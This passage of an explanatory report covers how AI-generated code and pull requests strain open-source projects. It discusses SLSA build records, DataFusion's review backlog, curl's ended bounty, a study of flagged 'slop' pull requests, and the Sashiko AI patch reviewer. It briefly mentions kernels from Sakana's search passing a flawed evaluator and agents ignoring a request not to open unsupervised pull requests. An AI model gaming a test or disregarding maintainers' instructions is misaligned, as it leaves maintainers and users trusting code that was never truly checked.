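SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for recording how a file was built. The record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single byte, along with the source version and build instructions that produced it. SLSA has three levels for builds:

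| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps |

A level 3 record shows that the service packed only the public source. If distributors had required one for xz archives, they would have refused any archive that Jia Tan had altered on a private computer, because its fingerprint would not have matched the record. Jia Tan would then have had to put the whole script in the repository, where other people could read it, though they might still have overlooked it, as they overlooked the test files.

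A build record connects the released program to its source, but it doesn't show that the source is good. With machine-discovered code, it also doesn't show how the source was made, because the source file is itself the output of a program. A perfect SLSA record for BoringSSL would lead back to a file of assembly, but not to the program that generated the file.

### A record of the search

A project could extend the record to cover the search that found the code. For a GPU kernel, it might look like this invented example:

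```
output:      relu_kernel.cu, with its fingerprint
generator:   search program, language model, versions, settings
start:       PyTorch reference, version
seed:        8127
evaluator:   test program version, inputs, tolerance, timing method
candidates:  300 tried, 41 passed
checks:      tests hidden from the search, results
submitter:   name of the responsible person
```

The seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. With the same seed and settings, a simple random search should find the same code again, so a reviewer could confirm where it came from. CryptOpt's choices also depend on measured running times, so background noise could reverse a close decision and change every later step. Its users would have to save the list of changes it kept as well. If a search uses a language model, the company may withdraw the model, and then nobody could repeat the search.

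Recording the evaluator would help maintainers more, because reviewers would know where to expect shortcuts. For instance, if the record showed that all the test inputs were positive, a reviewer of the ReLU kernel would know to try negative ones. The number of candidates would show how many chances there were for a wrong kernel to pass by luck.

The record would also help if someone later found a fault in the evaluator. After users exposed the flaw in Sakana's test, for example, every kernel that had passed it became suspect. A project with records could list those kernels and retest them. Corbet gives a similar reason for recording which model helped with a patch, but a known fault in an evaluator is a more specific warning than a model's name, and a maintainer can act on it without waiting for a court ruling.

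Contributors who write these records themselves can make mistakes or lie, as they can with the Assisted-by tag. A hosted service could run the search and sign the record, at least when the search doesn't need unusual hardware. Where a sound checker exists, maintainers can avoid most of the problem by rerunning it on the code, as BoringSSL's developers did.

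## Apache DataFusion in 2026: more proposals than reviewers can read

LLVM's rule that contributors must be able to answer questions works only if maintainers have time to ask them. In autumn 2026 the maintainers of Apache DataFusion were running out of time to do so. DataFusion is a query engine, the part of a data system that works out how to answer a request such as "total sales for each month" and computes the result. Developers build it into many data systems, so a mistake in it can give wrong answers to people who have never heard of it.

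Andrew Lamb, a DataFusion maintainer, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. From June to October, the number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled.

Lamb thinks that most of the new requests came from short prompts to coding agents and that hardly anyone read the output before sending it. He can't be certain, but the pace of the requests supports his view. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some submitted over 500 requests.

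### Cheap to write, slow to read

Contributing to DataFusion used to require learning Rust (its programming language), the project's code and its procedures. Lamb took that effort as evidence that a newcomer cared about the project, and felt he owed them a proper review in return. He can no longer rely on that evidence, because language models reduce the work of contributing. They don't reduce the work of reviewing, which is the imbalance behind LLVM's rule.

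If each of those 12 requests needed an hour of review, one account created 12 hours of review work in less than three hours. Apache DataFusion's developer guide describes review bandwidth as "currently our most limited resource".

A backlog grows by the difference between arrivals and reviews. Suppose that 300 requests are already waiting and that reviewers can deal with 45 a week:

| New requests per week | Weekly change in backlog | Backlog after 13 weeks |
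|---|---|---|
| 40 | −5 | 235 |
| 45 | 0 | 300 |
| 60 | +15 | 495 |
| 90 | +45 | 885 |

If reviewers finish 45 requests a week, a 50% increase in new requests, from 60 a week to 90, makes the backlog grow three times as fast. If they took requests in order, a new one would wait nearly seven weeks behind 300 others and eleven weeks behind 500. Cutting new requests to 45 a week would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't shrink it.

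Long-standing contributors wait in the same queue. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, writes that he often takes weeks to get back to them, which he blames partly on his habit of starting too many things at once. Larger projects have also slowed down, such as improving how DataFusion chooses the order in which it joins tables.

### What DataFusion changed

After a discussion with the community, the project limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. Whoever ran the account that opened 12 would have had to choose the three that mattered most. Lamb finds these choices useful because they help him understand what a contributor wants.

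The project also tightened its rules on AI. In an early version of the policy, maintainers already asked authors to understand the core ideas of a patch and defend it during review. The contributor guide now allows AI use with "meaningful, task-specific human supervision", but not work from fully autonomous agents. The maintainers also added an instruction asking agents not to open pull requests without human oversight. Agents can ignore it, so maintainers now close such pull requests more quickly.

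Lamb had always been reluctant to close pull requests, but he now uses a script to identify prolific authors who probably put little effort into each one. Maintainers close these authors' requests if they leave review comments unanswered or answer them with what is clearly unedited agent output. Lamb had found such exchanges especially demoralising because he could have prompted a model himself.

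DataFusion also changed where its automated tests run. They used to run on the Apache Software Foundation's computing allowance for every proposed change, and on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. They now run in each contributor's own copy of the project, using the contributor's allowance, and start within minutes again.

In his own reviewing, Lamb gives first priority to people who use the software, because they know which changes are useful and have a reason to keep improving a patch until it is right. He then turns to past contributors, then to pull requests that other contributors have already approved, and then to those from GitHub accounts that are over a year old and have a reasonable history.

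Lamb also checks approved requests before they go into the code, because some maintainers now seem to approve patches solely on the word of a coding agent. He thinks this has made the code worse. He asks for changes much more often than he used to, and gives three examples of the results:

- One patch had long, obscure comments. After Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read them and explain them in their own words, it shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.
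- Another had more than 1,200 changed lines, and its tests made the change in behaviour hard to see. The merged version had 191 lines and showed the change clearly.
- Several authors had sent patches that each handled one more kind of subquery (a query inside another query). Each patch introduced bugs that produced wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution.

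The problem in the last example would have been hard to catch by reviewing any one patch, because it came from adding special cases one after another.

These measures haven't reduced the backlog. On 1 December Lamb wrote that the number of open requests was still climbing and that he didn't expect this to change. A limit on each account can't hold down the total when the number of accounts keeps rising. For example, 200 newcomers with three requests each would have 600 open. The queue might have grown faster without these measures, but Lamb doesn't give the numbers of merged and closed requests, which would help show whether it would have.

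### curl's bounty and GitHub's limits

Whereas DataFusion limited what people could send, the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, removed an incentive to send reports by ending its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. The bounty had paid people who reported security flaws. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, reports that the programme had confirmed 87 flaws since April 2019 and paid out more than $100,000.

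The share of reports to curl that described a real flaw fell from more than 15 per cent in earlier years to less than 5 per cent from 2025. Maintainers now had to read more than 20 reports to find each real flaw, up from fewer than seven. curl's author blamed a surge in AI-written reports, but said reports without obvious signs of AI had also become worse. People can still report flaws, but they aren't paid for it.

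According to its author, curl hasn't had the same trouble with pull requests because nobody has to review one until it has passed all 200 of the project's automated test jobs. This works well against patches that break something, but less well against the ones Lamb complains about, which are often "correct" yet solve the wrong problem or one nobody has.

GitHub has given every project ways to restrict submissions. In February 2026, it let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has given direct access. In June, it added a limit on how many pull requests each outsider can have open. Since 28 October, maintainers have been able to automatically exempt accounts from that limit if they are old enough or have had enough pull requests merged in that project.

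### The 1,786 flagged requests

DataFusion and curl are only two projects. To measure the problem more widely, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories. They looked for titles and labels in which maintainers had called a pull request "slop", "ai spam" or something similar. After removing false matches they had 1,786 requests from 76 repositories, the earliest from July 2024. The monthly numbers rose steeply:

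| Month | Flagged requests opened |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13 |
| October 2025 | 50 |
| January 2026 | 62 |
| May 2026 | 342 |
| July 2026 | 335 |

Part of this rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". Two repositories, the machine-learning library transformers and the Python package Click, received 42 per cent of the requests.

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 requests. The sample contains only requests that maintainers had already flagged, and a good AI-written patch would rarely be flagged, so the low merge rate doesn't show that AI-written patches are almost always bad. The count of 76 repositories is a minimum, because many projects close poor requests without flagging them.

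A maintainer can't identify a bad pull request by its size. Half of the flagged requests changed no more than 37 lines, and the median request had one commit and changed two files. Those commit and file counts match the medians in a study of ordinary pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which projects merged about 85 per cent.

Raskin and colleagues also recorded the reasons that maintainers gave. In 439 cases they gave none, which may be a sign of fatigue, although most of these cases came from the two repositories with the most flagged requests. Other common reasons were:

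| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-written, with no other reason | 117 |
| Duplicated another open request | 76 |
| Didn't fix the problem | 64 |
| Failed to build | 42 |

A program can easily detect a failed build, but recognising a change that makes no sense takes someone who knows the project, and that person's time is scarce.

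The study also suggests why per-account limits may not be enough. The flagged requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had only one request. A limit of three would have stopped the most prolific accounts, one of which had 52 flagged requests, but would not have affected most of the others.

Raskin and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of 294 repositories, which found that pull requests rose in 2025 while the share that projects merged fell, especially for one-time contributors.

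### Better fixes for SwiftTerm

Some maintainers welcome the new contributions. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal windows, and estimates that about 80 per cent of its pull requests now involve AI. De Icaza (2026) writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that the early AI fixes he saw treated symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that over the past year they have improved to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

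Users used to send him bug reports, which he might fix if he had a free evening. Now they often send a fix as well. Even when the code needs more work, he has a starting point and evidence that a real person ran into a real problem.

De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review a patch before he reads it line by line. He says they regularly find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. He passes their findings on to the contributor, or finishes the fix himself if it is important and the contributor has disappeared.

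De Icaza's experience does not necessarily conflict with Lamb's. Most of the people who write to de Icaza use SwiftTerm and want a particular bug fixed, and Lamb gives such people the highest priority. De Icaza has also met contributors who paste his comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces, and he finds them as infuriating as Lamb does. But he gets few of them, and he acknowledges that his way of reviewing would be hard to scale up for a project with a handful of overstretched maintainers.

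De Icaza mainly disagrees with projects that judge a patch by how someone wrote it. He offered the game engine Godot a small fix that his team had already tested in production. He disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot rejected the fix under its rules. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements in its own copy of Godot, and AI has made that copy easy to maintain, so he has little reason to keep offering them.

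### What happens to newcomers

Lamb prioritizes patches partly by who sent them. A newcomer has no record of past contributions, and can't build one if maintainers always review other people's patches first. Lamb concedes this but says "motivated contributors will find a way". He also thinks newcomers lose less than they once would have, because an AI tool can now teach them a language or framework faster than an overworked maintainer can.

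That second reply treats reviewing as a way to teach programming, but reviewing also trains future maintainers. Fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects say in *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) that mentoring helps keep them going. If they lose it, more of them may leave, and newcomers will have fewer people to learn from. One maintainer had accused a contributor of using AI, and the contributor replied that they had written the code by hand the night before.

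Reputation filters can also let in malicious contributors. Wasser has heard of automated accounts that build trust with valid contributions before someone uses them to do harm. GitHub's exemptions for old accounts and past merges would not stop a patient attacker like the one behind the xz backdoor, who spent years earning trust. Chiang therefore argues that tighter limits can reduce submissions but shouldn't count as a security measure. He would rather have outsiders help review and test, and have projects recognise that work as a contribution.

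DataFusion's limit of three is less restrictive than a ban because a newcomer with one good patch can still submit it. The only likely drawback is a longer wait for an answer. Reviewing other people's patches would be another way into the project if maintainers gave credit for it.

### AI reviewers for Linux

Language models might also help with review if they can write more patches than people can read. Google engineers have built Sashiko, which uses language models to review proposed Linux patches. It reads the surrounding code as well as the changed lines and sends its comments by email. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited how fast large open-source projects can develop.

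Sashiko's developers tested it on 1,000 recent kernel bugs, using the tags that link a fix to the patch that caused the problem. Running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53 per cent of them, up from just over 30 per cent a couple of months earlier, according to *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Some of the rest, such as performance problems, are very hard to find by reading code.

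Human reviewers had missed every bug in the test, because a bug caught in review never reaches the kernel and so can't appear in the sample. Sashiko's README cites those misses in describing the result as "already above the human level" in some sense. The result shows that Sashiko finds many bugs that people miss, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that Sashiko finds more bugs than people do.

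False alarms are harder to measure. The README gives a rate well within 20 per cent, based on limited manual checks. *The role of LLMs in patch review* describes a March 2026 proposal by Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, to make patch authors respond to Sashiko's comments. Morton said that about 60 per cent of Sashiko's reviews identified actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, who also works on that code, objected that this figure counted whole reviews, not individual comments.

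Sashiko's success rate can be much higher when counted by review than by comment. Suppose it writes ten reviews with four comments each, and six of the reviews contain one correct comment each. Its success rate is 60 per cent by review, but 34 of the 40 comments are wrong.

A human reviewer who makes a mistaken comment at least learns something from the answer. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the dispute, pm215 (2026) argues that false alarms from an automated tool are "pure loss". Developers who see too many of them may also start to ignore the real bugs.

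*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by someone who works on Linux at Microsoft, sorts 466 findings on memory-management patches by subject. About 84 per cent concerned the patch or how it interacted with existing code, and about 9 per cent concerned older bugs nearby. Only 19 per cent of reviews mentioned older bugs, but in those reviews they took up an average of 28 per cent of the text. About one contributor in five therefore received a report about somebody else's bug, perhaps with an implied duty to deal with it. The analysis didn't check whether the findings were correct.

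Kernel developers remain divided. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (May 2026) complained of "useless noise" and objected that the bot had issued a formal reviewer's statement, which only a person can make. A reply in the same thread describes a better experience with ext4, a widely used Linux file system. The ext4 developers first had Sashiko send reviews only to the patch's author and the maintainer. They found the false-alarm rate low enough to ask for the reviews on their public mailing list.

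Linus Torvalds defended such tools in July, calling AI "clearly a useful" tool and saying that Linux was not an anti-AI project (Ferreira 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). In August, the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski described running several leading models on each patch to weed out invented findings (Posch 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). This should help when only one model produces a false finding, but less when the models make the same error.

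### Whether AI reviewers save time

None of these figures measures maintainers' time. Sashiko may save somebody days of debugging by catching a bug early, but its comments also give people more to read. They are most likely to save a maintainer time if the patch's author deals with them before the maintainer reviews it. De Icaza reports saving hours, but he knows his library well enough to judge the comments quickly.

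An AI reviewer also doesn't make a useless patch worth reading. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that Stoakes was stepping back because of AI-written patches, months after Sashiko had begun reviewing them. He estimated that low-quality AI work made up about half of what he saw, "if not more". The same month, Torvalds thought the number of AI-written patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Both could be right, since the total could fall while one part of the kernel still gets more patches than its reviewers can handle.

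Someone also has to pay for the models. De Icaza pays for his own, and Kicinski has a budget for Meta's. Smaller projects may have more trouble finding a sponsor. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, DataFusion's parent organisation, took in about $2.4 million.
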